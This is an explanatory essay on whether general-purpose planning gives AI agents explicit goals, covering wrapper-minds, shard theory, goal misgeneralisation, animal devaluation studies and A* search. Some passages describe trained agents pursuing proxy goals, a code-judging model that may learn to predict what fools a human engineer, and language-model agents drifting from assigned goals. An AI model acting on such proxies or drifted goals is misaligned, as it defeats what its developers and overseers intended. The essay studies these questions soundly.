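# Does general-purpose planning lead AI agents to pursue explicit goals?

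## What is the question, and who disagrees about it?

General-purpose planning is the ability to take a goal, even an unfamiliar one, and work out how to reach it. People do this all the time, and AI agents increasingly do too. AI safety researchers disagree about whether this ability leads an agent to pursue explicit goals. Some expect an agent that can plan for any goal to have goals of its own, explicitly represented inside it, and perhaps eventually only one. Others think learned habits, each triggered by particular circumstances, could steer even a very capable agent. The answer affects how we should expect such an agent to behave in situations its training didn't cover, and whether anyone could persuade it to give up a goal.

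Video games without instructions make a good test case. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) gave 64 people games to figure out from scratch, told them that the goal of each game was unknown, and asked them to think aloud while they looked for it. In a game code-named TU93, one player decided before the 14th action that a green endpoint was the goal and headed for it, although the player got no confirmation until after the 23rd. A player of the same game described an enemy as following the player's path and planned to lead it on a detour.

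To play like this, a player needs to have some idea of what each move will do, choose an outcome to aim for, and plan a series of moves to reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which made the games, gives a similar list in *ARC-AGI-3*: exploring, modelling the environment, setting a goal without being told one, and planning. In March 2026, the leading AI systems scored below 1% on these games. By October, Liu and colleagues described language models as saturating the public games when given a well-designed harness (the software around a model that supplies things like memory and tools).

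One such system, in *Twin* (2026), uses a coding agent that writes a program to predict how the game will respond. The agent also writes several rival tests for what might count as winning, and picks the most efficient plan. The goal is highly explicit because it is code that the agent can read, drop or replace. But people designed the system this way, so it shows that explicit goals are sufficient for playing the game, but not whether they are necessary.

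General-purpose planning may not lead agents to pursue explicit goals. Someone who has played video games for years might move towards the odd-coloured object at the end of a path without thinking about a goal, and in TU93 their moves could look much the same as those of a player who has one. The foundation tried to keep out luck and habit. Its games contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green meaning "go", and random play had to fail at every level after the tutorial over a million steps. Even so, in 37 of the 144 human playthroughs that Liu and colleagues analysed, players compared what they saw to something familiar. One player thought an object was a Mario-style teleport pipe, tried it, and gave up the idea.

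### The basic vocabulary

In this debate, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, whether a person, a robot or a language model with access to a computer. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* defines terminal goals, or final goals, as ends in themselves and instrumental goals as means to an end. The game players had several instrumental goals. Reaching the green endpoint was a means to finishing the level, which was a means to finishing the study and getting paid. The money was presumably a means to something else.

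An agent's world model is the information in it that predicts what each action will do in each situation. For example, part of a world model for another of the games is the rule that if the player presses left and the cell to the left is clear, the player moves one cell left. Liu and colleagues use the term more broadly and count a player's understanding of the goal as part of the world model. The narrower sense suits this question better, because a rule about what pressing left does is as useful to a player who wants to go left as to one who wants to avoid it. *Twin* also shows a practical difference between a world model and a goal. An agent can check its predictions against every move it makes, but it has to explore to find out whether it has the right goal.

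A heuristic is a learned rule or tendency to respond to a kind of situation with a kind of action, without working out the consequences, such as "When an enemy is near, back away." An agent that reasons "If I go round the long way, this enemy will follow me and leave the exit free" needs a world model and a reason to reach the exit.

The word "goal" covers two different things. An agent has an explicit goal if it represents the goal in a form that its planning can read, use and change. It has an implicit goal if its behaviour tends to produce some outcome although nothing inside it represents that outcome as a goal. The two are hard to tell apart from the outside. Liu and colleagues point out that a player who keeps pushing an object might be experimenting, carrying out a solution or persisting in a mistake, and the record of moves looks the same in each case. What players say helps to distinguish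 them. Human players had at least one candidate goal in mind on 36 of the 57 occasions when they had not settled what the goal of a level was, and AI agents did on 79 of 83. Both groups can therefore treat a goal as something to guess at and revise, at least when the task is to find one. This does not settle whether they also carry explicit goals of their own from one task to the next.

### Why the training objective need not be the goal

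In reinforcement learning, an agent tries things, a reward function scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts the agent to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The measure used for scoring is called the training objective, usually written R. An agent may not have R as its goal even after thousands of rounds of correction towards it, so looking at how developers trained the agent may not settle the question.

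General-purpose planning may not lead AI agents to pursue explicit goals. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. The mouse was rewarded for reaching the cheese, but in most training mazes the cheese was in the top left corner, so going to the corner scored almost as well as going to the cheese.

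Suppose that the cheese is outside the corner in a fraction α of the mazes, and that the best possible score in any maze is 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses nothing in the ordinary mazes and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. Real training is imperfect and can stop anywhere within some small margin ε of the best average. If α is no bigger than ε, training may well stop at a corner-seeking mouse. In the experiments, standard training kept producing such mice until the cheese was away from the corner in about one maze in ten.

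This is usually called goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for something other than R. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of an agent trained to collect a coin in a platform game, where the coin was always at the end of the level. When the coin was moved, the agent still ran competently to the end and generally ignored the coin. More examples of the right kind would help in both cases, but it isn't always obvious which examples those are. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an agent that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, from labels that are never wrong. The agent might learn to predict whether the code is correct, or what a human engineer would say about it. Both fit the training data equally well, and they give different answers only on code that would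 fool the engineer.

None of this shows that the mouse has an explicit goal of reaching the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say only that it behaves "as if" it were pursuing one. The network might represent the corner and plan a route to it, or it might just have a set of tendencies to go up and left.

The same caution applies to a more surprising result. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, and then trained most of them on a second target object. They then recorded which object each agent went to when offered a pair. The choices were fairly orderly, even though the training objective did not determine most of them. A single score for each object was enough to predict which one the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to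 fit the scores. Preferences from the first stage of training also survived the second, even for features that the second target lacked. So these agents had something like preferences, shaped by their whole training history. But the scores summarise behaviour, and either a planner with explicit goals or a well-organised set of habits could produce that behaviour.

### What a wrapper-mind is

Much writing about advanced AI assumes much more than this about an agent's goals. In *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, posted on the discussion forum LessWrong on 17 June 2022, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist called the kind of agent this writing assumes a "wrapper-mind". An earlier post by nostalgebraist used the longer name "fixed-terminal-goal-directed wrapper" and criticized people writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, for repeatedly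 taking the same set of assumptions for granted.

The bundle starts with a single final goal. This goal could be complex, such as a long and detailed specification of how the whole world should be. It makes no difference whether it is called a goal, a preference ordering or a utility function (a rule that scores every outcome by how good it is).

This goal is also fixed, in that nothing in the agent's own workings will ever change it. This requires more than consistency, since a person could have perfectly consistent preferences today and different ones in ten years. nostalgebraist gives the example of a person who loves spaceships at eight, astronautical engineering at eighteen and the theory of spin glasses at thirty. A wrapper-mind would acquire the thirty-year-old's abilities but keep using them to pursue what the eight-year-old meant by "spaceships".

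The goal governs the wrapper, the agent's outermost loop, which decides what the agent does next by choosing which of the agent's abilities to use and how to use them. (A weaker version says only that the agent behaves as though it had such a loop.) Finally, the abilities inside the wrapper cannot change the goal, however sophisticated they are, even if they include reflecting on ethics or noticing that the goal is confused.

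The wrapper does not explain why the agent is good at anything. Suppose an AI whose final goal is to make paperclips also plays excellent chess. Its strength at chess comes from a routine that searches for winning moves, rather than from the goal of making paperclips. The original post extends the point to much broader abilities, such as planning, proving theorems or working out what other people are thinking. Each of them serves whatever smaller goal the agent is pursuing at the time. The wrapper-mind model still requires a fixed goal above and separate from all of these abilities, and nostalgebraist asks why anyone should expect one.

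### Three claims that are easy to run together

The argument about wrapper-minds is hard to follow partly because people on both sides move between claims of quite different strength:

- Capable agents plan. To do well in unfamiliar surroundings, an agent has to work out the consequences of its actions, and heuristics alone won't do.
- Planners have explicit goals. An agent that plans must represent what it is planning for, and some of what it represents in this way must be its own, lasting beyond the task in hand.
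- Those goals reduce to one fixed goal. Whatever an agent seems to pursue from day to day, all of it serves a single final goal that nothing inside the agent can revise.

You can accept that planning involves representing a goal without accepting that planners have lasting goals of their own. The system in *Twin* represents a goal while planning, but it adopts its candidate goals for one game and drops them when they stop fitting. You can also accept that planners have lasting goals of their own but deny that these reduce to a single goal. Most people would probably describe themselves that way.

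An example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, shows how easy it is to slide from planning for explicit goals to having a single fixed purpose. A chess move wins a game, which wins a tournament, which wins prize money, which pays for a rental car, which gets you to the supermarket for milk. This is planning across very different domains, and the milk is clearly an explicit goal. But the example doesn't show whether getting milk serves some fixed purpose that governs the rest of your life. nostalgebraist claims, as a human being, to reason this way without an outermost loop that steers all of it towards one end.

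Another version of the claim about one fixed goal is about what agents eventually become. Several people who replied to nostalgebraist accepted that the first very capable AIs might have shifting or unclear goals, but expected those AIs to turn into wrapper-minds later, or to build them. Evidence about today's agents neither refutes nor supports this version.

### Who holds what

nostalgebraist has no quarrel with the idea that capable agents plan. The doubt is about the wrapper. Powerful general abilities seem to work without a fixed goal on top, and if wrapper-minds are avoidable then avoiding them should be a priority, because no argument could ever change what such an agent was for.

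Thane Ruthenis defends the model in *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*. He claims that training that produces a sufficiently strong agent will produce one that explicitly represents R and pursues it, and that this agent will pursue R alone, at the expense of everything else. Ruthenis presents this as a tendency, since real training would be messy, might stop halfway, and would not produce a pure wrapper-mind. One critic replied that the post had merged the question of how an agent's motives are organised with the question of what they are directed at. An agent could be a pure wrapper-mind and still care about something other than R, just as the mouse might care only about the corner.

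Alex Turner and Quintin Pope's shard theory starts instead from context. It is primarily an account of human values, which they describe as "shards", or influences on decisions that reinforcement has built up and particular contexts activate. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner was then a postdoc, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile activates the brain's reward centre, and the brain then strengthens and generalises the thoughts that led up to it, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. This creates an influence that affects later decisions when friendship is at stake but may have no effect when it isn't. A mind made of many such influences could plan very well without any one of them controlling all the others.

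Ruthenis agrees that shards are real and that agents are made of them at one stage. The disagreement is over whether agents develop past that stage.

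## What makes a goal explicit?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because anyone playing the rival could usually count on chasing its queen around the board. The program contained many explicit representations, but none meant anything like "I should get my queen out early."

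Robert Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, replies that we should look at what the program represents while running, rather than at its code. Suppose the code has a rule that, in certain circumstances, the program should adopt the goal of bringing out its highest-rated piece. If those circumstances usually come up early in the game, the running program will regularly construct the explicit goal of bringing out its queen and keep that goal for a few moves, even though no line of code mentions queens.

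Cummins finds this version boring and describes others in which the program never constructs the goal. In one, the program considers its lowest-rated pieces first and turns to the queen only if it finds no acceptable move with the others. Its scoring favours aggressive moves, which are rare early on, so it gets to the queen too soon. In another, the program has poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board, and good opponents exploit them until only the queen can protect its knights, so early queen moves are really the opponent's goal. Cummins argues that even if the program contained a direct instruction to move the queen early, it wouldn't believe that it should, because it would carry out the instruction without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when you pull it.

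The designer's remark describes all of these programs equally well, but a goal of moving the queen produces the queen moves only in the boring version. You could tell the programs apart by changing the situation. If a pawn blocks the queen, a program that has the goal and can plan should look for a way to clear a path. The program with poor tactics should keep its queen at home when its opponent is too weak to exploit those tactics.

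Dennett's own view puts less weight on this difference. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes it as the view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical system or an artefact. Attributing beliefs and desires may be enough to beat a chess program, but it isn't enough to work out what an agent would do in an unfamiliar situation, where programs that have always behaved alike may behave differently.

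### Four tests

Four tests help to show whether an agent has an explicit goal:

- Someone can decode the goal from the agent's internal state.
- Changing that state changes the agent's behaviour accordingly.
- The agent's planning can combine the goal with new facts.
- The agent can report the goal.

An agent can pass some of these and fail others.

Researchers often decode information with a probe, a small model that learns to predict that information from a network's internal activity. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses probes to look for information about the goal before and after the agent reasons. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the agent may not use it. Cummins illustrates this with directions such as "two lefts, a right, opposite the blue station wagon." They will get you to a house,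 and someone with a detailed map could use them to work out where it is, but they don't represent its location. If you had one set of directions to Cummins's house and another to his friend Paul's, you couldn't tell whether they lived in the same place without following both, on the ground or on a map. Similarly, a sufficiently powerful probe might compute the goal from activity that doesn't represent it.

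A probe can also find the right concepts but get the goal wrong. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" might be active whether a system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even finding the whole proposition isn't enough to identify a goal, since a system could represent a war as a goal, a past event or a hypothetical. A network could also have a goal stored in its weights that a probe of its current activity could miss, just as you still believe that Paris is the capital of France while you are asleep.

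A thermostat passes the first two tests easily. Chalmers thinks it plausibly represents the current temperature and has the goal of reaching, say, 70 degrees. You can read the goal off the dial, and if you turn the dial, the heating changes to match. But if someone opens a window, the thermostat can only keep heating, because it can't combine its goal with the fact that closing the window would help. The dial also doesn't show whether the goal is 70 degrees in the room or 70 degrees at the sensor. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises this as a general problem, since researchers have trouble distinguishing a goal from a more detailed version of it, whether they study behaviour or internal activity.

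*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) suggests that combining goals with knowledge of the world is perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. If a runner wants to avoid injury and learns that regular stretching helps, the runner starts stretching, without first getting injured a few times. Goals also combine with each other. A runner who wants to run the Boston Marathon and avoid injury will still train, but lengthen the practice runs gradually.

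Habits don't combine the way explicit goals do. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that knows the best route for collecting a big cheese and a small blue one, and the best route for collecting the big cheese and a small pink one. If it averages the two routes, it may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. To get all three, it has to combine the goals first and then work out a new route. So one way to look for explicit goals is to give an agent two familiar goals together and see whether it finds a plan that isn't a blend of the old ones.

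A language model's own report of its goal is the easiest evidence to get. *Technical Report* (2025) studies whether language-model agents drift from their assigned goals. Some of its agents manage investment portfolios, with competing aims of raising profits and cutting emissions, and state their goals at the end of the simulation. When the only pressure on these agents was a goal switch partway through, those that stated a drifted goal almost always gave a mixture of the assigned goal and the competing one. Only GPT-4o mini ever gave the competing goal outright.

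These answers are informative, but reporting a goal isn't the same as acting on it. A programmer could make Dennett's chess program print "I want to get my queen out early" at the start of every game. This report would be accurate even though the added line had no effect on the program's moves. Rats can't report their goals, but they can combine a goal with new facts surprisingly well.

### Making the reward worthless

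Psychologists test this with a method called outcome devaluation. They train an animal to work for a reward, make the reward worthless, and see whether the animal still works for it.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them another food that didn't depend on pressing. They then gave one group an aversion to the food from the lever, and a control group an aversion to the free food. According to *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005), the rats pressed for sucrose pellets, and injections of lithium chloride made them ill after they ate the pellets. The rats then got the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced food. The rats with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less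 than the control group.

The missing food matters because, if the lever had still delivered pellets, the rats could have learned from the nasty taste to stop pressing. Without pellets, they had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now disgusting. The control group had also been ill and gone off a food, and a later test confirmed that its aversion was about as strong, so illness and aversion alone don't explain the difference. A habit, in these psychologists' sense, is a direct link from seeing the lever to pressing it. The pellets aren't part of that link, so making them disgusting shouldn't weaken it.

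*A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes the classic finding that longer training changes the effect of devaluation. After moderate training, devaluing the food reduces pressing, but after extensive training the animals keep pressing for food they no longer want. You might not have noticed any difference in kind between the two behaviors during training. As Dickinson put it in 1985, the same activity can be an action or a habit, depending on the training.

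Dickinson thought an animal forms a habit because it stops experiencing a connection between how much it presses and how much food it gets, not because of the amount of training itself. A weak connection can have the same effect after only a little training. *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, a review by Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues, reports that habits form faster when food becomes available after a certain time than when it depends on the number of presses. This fits Dickinson's account, because pressing faster gains little when the food depends on time.

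An animal that has formed a habit hasn't necessarily lost the goal. Watson and colleagues describe experiments in which disabling the dorsolateral striatum, a part of the brain, made rats' habitual behaviour goal-directed again, which suggests that the rats still knew what the lever was for. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues (1995) made food less attractive by letting rats eat beforehand instead of making them ill. Heavily trained rats kept pressing the lever if they had only some experience of eating the pellets when they weren't hungry, but pressed less if they had more. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity*, mice with long training kept pressing the lever after the food was devalued, but their licking and their checks for food still changed with its value. So an animal can represent an outcome,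 and even act on it in some ways, while a habit controls other behaviour. There is no obvious reason why an AI agent couldn't do the same.

The test isn't perfect, because an animal may press less without having worked anything out. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar solution. After a single illness, the rats did less of the second action but not of the first. They did less of the first only if they had tasted the sugar again and found they disliked it. Balleine and colleagues think that the action closest to the reward responds to a simpler kind of learned attraction, while the earlier action depends on the value the rat has learned from tasting.

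Carrying on is even harder to interpret. The animal might be confused or exploring, as Watson and colleagues note, or it might still want the reward. This last possibility has complicated studies of people. One well-known experiment found that people trained for three days kept pressing keys for food they were already full of, while people trained for one day did not. Three later studies failed to replicate this. In two of them, most people kept pressing however long they had trained, and the researchers concluded that habits had formed within a day.

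Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people simply wanted the food for later. They ran a similar experiment with 107 people, using money instead of food, and devalued one of the rewards by turning it into a loss. Longer training again made no difference, and this time most people behaved in a goal-directed way. Those who seemed to act out of habit were more likely to have misunderstood that the reward was now a loss. They may have had an explicit goal all along, which the researchers had failed to make worthless to them.

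If an agent stops working for a reward once the reward becomes worthless, that is fairly good evidence that it represents the reward. If it carries on, researchers need to check what else it might be pursuing.

### Noises in a forest at night

Thane Ruthenis, who defends the wrapper-mind model, examines how something an agent merely does could become something it can plan with. He imagines a person camping in an unfamiliar forest at night who hears crunching nearby, is suddenly alarmed, looks towards the noise and gets ready to fight. Ruthenis attributes this reaction to procedural knowledge. A learned process, or shard, has detected the situation and produced the urge, and the camper may have no idea why they feel it.

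Being on guard also has an implicit goal. It makes sense because it keeps predators from surprising the camper, but nothing in the camper needs to represent this.

Afterwards, the camper might reflect on what happened and conclude that it is wise to be on guard when you hear such noises at night. The knowledge is now explicit, and much more useful. The camper can avoid pitching a tent beside a waterfall, where it would be hard to hear anything coming, or teach the rule to a child. The camper might then ask what the rule is for, and adopt the explicit goal of not being ambushed. That leads to precautions that have nothing to do with noises, such as looking out for strange smells or movement in the grass. It also lets the camper ignore the alarm in a forest that has no predators. (Ruthenis thinks agents go on to merge goals like this into more general ones.)

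Cummins gives the example of an appliance that won't start. Most of us remember that appliances don't work when unplugged, and infer that we should check the plug. An expert just checks the plug, which is quicker, but the rest of us have a belief we could also use for something else, such as stopping an appliance that won't switch off by unplugging it.

Alex Turner, one of the originators of shard theory, asks what the word "explicit" adds. Suppose a network has a circuit that detects cats, connected to a circuit that represents animals. How does an "explicit" world model differ from one that just has connections like that? Everything in a neural network is ultimately connections between circuits, so "explicit" needs a definition that makes the difference clear.

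Ruthenis replies that knowledge is explicit if the planner can access it, because the agent can then use it much more flexibly. If the connection only runs one way, seeing a cat might activate the idea of an animal, but with explicit knowledge the agent could also start from wanting an animal for company and arrive at getting a cat. Ruthenis admits that the definition is somewhat circular, since he counts only what is accessible in this way as part of the world model. I don't think that makes it useless, because one can still check whether a piece of knowledge is used in plans that it wasn't learned for.

 

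Explicitness still comes in degrees, because a planner can take a habit into account without knowing what the habit is for. Ruthenis acknowledges that people can use procedural knowledge in planning by vividly imagining a situation and seeing how they react. Someone planning a trip could picture the dark forest, notice their alarm and pack a torch, without learning what sets the alarm off. Turner adds that an agent that learns to predict its own future would also come to foresee its habits. It would know, for example, that it will probably stop and stare at the doughnuts instead of leaving the grocery store as planned. Ruthenis answers that this is a separate process modelling the habits from the outside, and that the habits themselves are no easier to read.

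Ruthenis often describes explicit knowledge as "conscious". In this debate, a goal is conscious if the agent can report it and use it in planning, regardless of whether the agent feels anything. The camper feels the alarm strongly but may have no access to its purpose, while the game-playing system in *Twin* can read and rewrite its goals as code even if it feels nothing.

Chalmers similarly separates goals from desires. He notes that it is less controversial to say that AI systems have goals than that they have desires, because people don't usually think having a goal requires a mind. On one theory that *AI Wellbeing* discusses, desire depends on feelings such as pleasure, so an AI that couldn't feel anything couldn't desire anything. Even there, *AI Wellbeing* finds it conceivable that an agent could act out of duty without any pleasure. An AI with no desires in this sense could still have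 an explicit goal.

### Values in how an agent divides up possibilities

All four tests assume that the agent contains a goal to find. But the philosopher Sara Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that some of what we value is located in how we divide up the possibilities before we choose between them.

Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha's conscious thoughts, feelings and speech are secular. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy, and she still divides her days at sunset. Asking "meat or dairy?" can lead to a different meal from asking "spicy or not?", so her old values still affect what she does. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent, and in a sense still cares about keeping meat and dairy apart.

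One objection is that Masha's categories are just left over from her old values and aren't values themselves. Aronowitz accepts that this would be true of some artificial agents. For example, one robot in a hedge maze might trim the hedges, another find its way through and a third clear the paths. If their designer chose the best categories for each job, the first would represent the height of the hedges, the second a simple floor plan and the third the weight of the obstacles. You could guess each robot's job from its categories, but only because the designer chose them to suit that job.

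People's categories have other sources, including language. In one experiment, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely to press it when something changed direction, which matches a difference in how the two languages describe motion. Categories also persist in memory, and revising them every time our values changed would be risky and take a lot of work. Aronowitz argues that since we can't derive people's categories from their current explicit values, the categories contribute something of their own to what people value. The evidence for this is stronger for language than for cases like Masha's, since Aronowitz knows of no study that has looked for people's past values in their present categories.

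Her example of Hamza is more worrying for anyone searching for explicit goals. Hamza cares about birds and always picks the option he thinks will help them most. When he buys windows, he sorts them into single-pane and double-pane, and chooses double-pane because those are slightly better for birds. He knows that a visible coating would help birds much more, but it doesn't occur to him to sort the windows by coating. If Hamza were an AI agent, researchers might decode his goal of helping birds, confirm that it affected his choices, hear him report it sincerely, and still be wrong about which windows he would buy.

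You could say that Hamza fully values birds but is bad at thinking about windows. If he often leaves birds out of his categories, Aronowitz would say that he is ambivalent about them and could resolve this by changing either his categories or his explicit values. Either way, the practical problem is that an agent's choice of what to represent can favour some goals over others, though a rule about what pressing left does may be equally useful for any goal. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) likewise proposes that an agent's representation of its situation separates what is relevant to its goals from what isn't.

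## How does general-purpose planning work?

If you give people a fairly arbitrary goal, they will usually work out how to reach it. *What's General-Purpose Search*, by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022), gives the example of a man called Benito. Over a couple of years, Benito had to build a prototype of an office, deal with neighbours complaining about a party, ship books abroad in time for Christmas and make April Fools' jokes for a website. He did most of these jobs only once, but did them decently.

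Wentworth defines general-purpose search, or general-purpose planning, as a process that takes a goal from a fairly broad class and returns a plan that achieves the goal, or at least scores well on it. Gathering information, building a world model, carrying out the plan and noticing when it needs to change are separate abilities. A general-purpose planner doesn't have to solve every possible problem, which would take any computer far too long.

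You check a planner's work by predicting what its plan would lead to and comparing that with the goal. The definition doesn't require the planner itself to evaluate consequences in any particular way. Oliver Sourbut, commenting on the post, thinks this makes the definition slightly too broad. It might include a formula for fitting a line to data, which takes in a wide range of problems and returns the best answer without considering any alternatives. Sourbut would reserve the word "search" for processes that weigh up proposals. But a formula for fitting lines couldn't get books abroad by Christmas, so whether the definition includes it depends on how broad the class of goals has to be.

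### Planning without listing plans

Wentworth thinks many people have the wrong picture of planning. They imagine it as generating complete plans and throwing out the bad ones, which Wentworth calls "babble and prune". This is usually so inefficient that they doubt a trained AI system would do it.

Someone planning a trip to the grocery store can rule out a huge number of possible trips with a single thought, without imagining any of them. Their calendar is nearly full, so they look for a free slot first. Then they remember that frozen food needs to go straight into the freezer, so the slot should come just before they go home. There are plenty of stores, so they can choose one later, when they also work out the exact route and the space in the car.

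Leon Lang, another commenter, asked whether this just hides the babbling, since a computer asked which stores are open may still have to go through a list of stores. Wentworth replied that babbling is fine for small enough problems but fails on problems with many dimensions, where solutions are a tiny fraction of the possibilities, so most of the work is reducing a big problem to small ones.

### Finding a way through a maze

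The maze below has 13 open cells and two walls. An agent starts in B2 and must reach E2, moving one cell at a time up, down, left or right.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | | | | wall | |
| **2** | | start | | wall | goal |
| **1** | | | | | |

The state of this little world is the cell the agent is in, and the agent's world model consists of the map and the effect of each move. The shortest route takes five moves. Only two of the 4^5 = 1,024 possible five-move sequences reach the goal, so babbling would waste a lot of effort even here.

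A* (pronounced "A star") is a search method from 1968 that does much better. For each cell it reaches, it calculates

f = g + h,

where g is the number of moves it took to get there and h is an estimate of how many more it will take to reach the goal. A common estimate, which Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, use for their own mazes, is the Manhattan distance. This is the number of columns between the cell and the goal plus the number of rows, ignoring walls. From B2 to E2 it is 3 + 0 = 3.

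A* keeps a list of cells it has reached but not yet explored. At each step it explores the one with the lowest f, which means finding out where a single move from that cell could lead. Suppose that it breaks ties by choosing the cell with the lowest h, and then the cell nearest the top of the maze. The search goes like this:

| Step | Cell explored | g | h | f | New cells reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
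| 1 | B2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | C2 (f = 3); A2, B1 and B3 (f = 5) |
| 2 | C2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | C1 and C3 (f = 5) |
| 3 | C3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | none |
| 4 | C1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | D1 (f = 5) |
| 5 | D1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | E1 (f = 5) |
| 6 | E1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | E2 (f = 5) |
| 7 | E2 | 5 | 0 | 5 | none, because this is the goal |

A* then traces its steps back from E2 and returns the plan: right, down, right, right, up. The estimate was too low at first because it ignored the wall, and A* spent a step exploring the dead end at C3. But no route is shorter than the one it found. Three cells are still on the list, all with f = 5. Manhattan distance never overestimates the number of moves left, so any route through those cells must take at least five moves, and A* can stop without exploring them. On a bigger map, a huge network of paths could lie beyond such a cell, as the textbook chapter *Informed (Heuristic) Search* points out,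 and A* would never need to explore it.

Suppose the goal moves to A3 and everything else stays the same. C2, the most promising cell next to the start in the first run, now has an f of 4, while B3 and A2 both have an f of 2. A* explores B2, B3 and A3, but never C2, and returns the new plan "up, left". A* is retargetable, meaning that the same process serves a different goal when only the goal input changes.

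### Retargeting without planning

Suppose another agent has learned by trial and error which move to make in each cell to reach E2. It goes right in B2, down in C2, and so on. It reaches E2 as reliably as A* does, and more quickly, because it doesn't have to search. But if you move the goal to A3, it still goes to E2. The goal affected which moves it learned, but isn't an input to anything it does now.

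You could make this agent retargetable without making it plan, by giving it a separate table of moves for each of the 13 possible goals. If someone knocked down the wall at D2, a planner with an up-to-date map would go straight across, while the agent with the tables would keep taking the long way round until it had learned new ones. *Searching for Goals* reports something similar in a small trained agent. Its experiments suggest that the agent had goal-dependent reflexes, which the experimenters could at least partly retarget, but no long-term reasoning that they could retarget. So being able to redirect an agent isn't enough to show that it plans.

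The tables also quickly become impractical. Valmeekam and colleagues use mazes of 30 by 30 cells, and the tables for a single maze would need 900 × 899 = 809,100 entries if every cell were open. It becomes less plausible that an agent has simply memorised what to do as the range of goals and surroundings grows.

A planner can be learned from examples instead of written by hand. In _Beyond A*_, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to write out the steps of an A* search followed by the plan. They then trained it further on its own shorter searches. The final model found the best solution to 93.7% of unfamiliar box-pushing puzzles, using up to 26.8% fewer search steps than the version of A* it first learned from.

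The written steps may not show how such a model plans. Valmeekam and colleagues trained some models on mazes paired with steps from other mazes. These models found correct plans about as often as models trained on the right steps, and did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Given a maze and a goal, they return a plan, so within a narrow class of problems they do what Wentworth's definition requires, even though the search they write out has nothing to do with the maze they are solving.

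### Why subgoals help

Every route from the left side of the maze to column E goes through D1. An agent that knows this can plan how to get to D1 and then how to get from there to E2. Even if it listed every possible sequence of moves, it would consider only 4^3 = 64 for the first part and 4^2 = 16 for the second, or 80 in total instead of 1,024.

The reduction is much greater for longer journeys. With four possible moves at each of ten steps, there are 4^10 = 1,048,576 sequences. If the agent knows where it should be after five steps, it can plan the two halves separately, which leaves 2 × 4^5 = 2,048 sequences. Even if it had to guess the halfway point from 20 candidates, it would consider at most 40,960 sequences, or about 4% of the original number.

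Wentworth gives the example of driving from Los Angeles to Seattle. A route planner looks for ways to get from Los Angeles to places such as San Francisco or Sacramento. Each of these is also a route-finding problem, and a retargetable planner can solve each one by running again with a different destination. Wentworth takes this as a reason to expect trained systems to contain retargetable planners.

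A planner that works like this constantly adopts and drops goals. While the agent plans the first part of its route through the maze, D1 is an explicit goal, and changing it would change the plan. But the agent pursues D1 only as a way to reach E2.

### Where the estimates come from

A* needed a good estimate of the distance to the goal. In planning research, "heuristic" often refers to an estimate like this, which guides a search without solving the problem. But Manhattan distance doesn't help a planner deal with neighbours complaining about a party. How can a planner handle a wide range of goals?

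One answer is problem relaxation, which *On the Discovery and Generation of Certain Heuristics* (Pearl, 1983) describes as deleting some of a problem's constraints and solving the easier problem that remains. If you delete the walls from the maze, the length of the shortest route to the goal is the Manhattan distance. The same method works for a puzzle in which you slide eight numbered tiles around a 3 × 3 board. If the tiles could move over each other, each could take the shortest route to its place, and the total number of moves would be an estimate of how many the real puzzle takes.

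An estimate made this way is never too high. *Heuristic Search*, from an earlier edition of the same textbook, explains that any solution to the full problem also solves the relaxed one, so the best relaxed solution can't be worse than the best real one. Because the estimate was never too high, A* could stop when it did. Pearl suspects that people also discover heuristics by imagining simplified problems, and the person planning a grocery trip does something like this when they think only about their calendar. Relaxing a problem doesn't always make it easier to solve. Letting the tiles jump diagonally as well may shorten solutions, but it adds moves to consider at every step.

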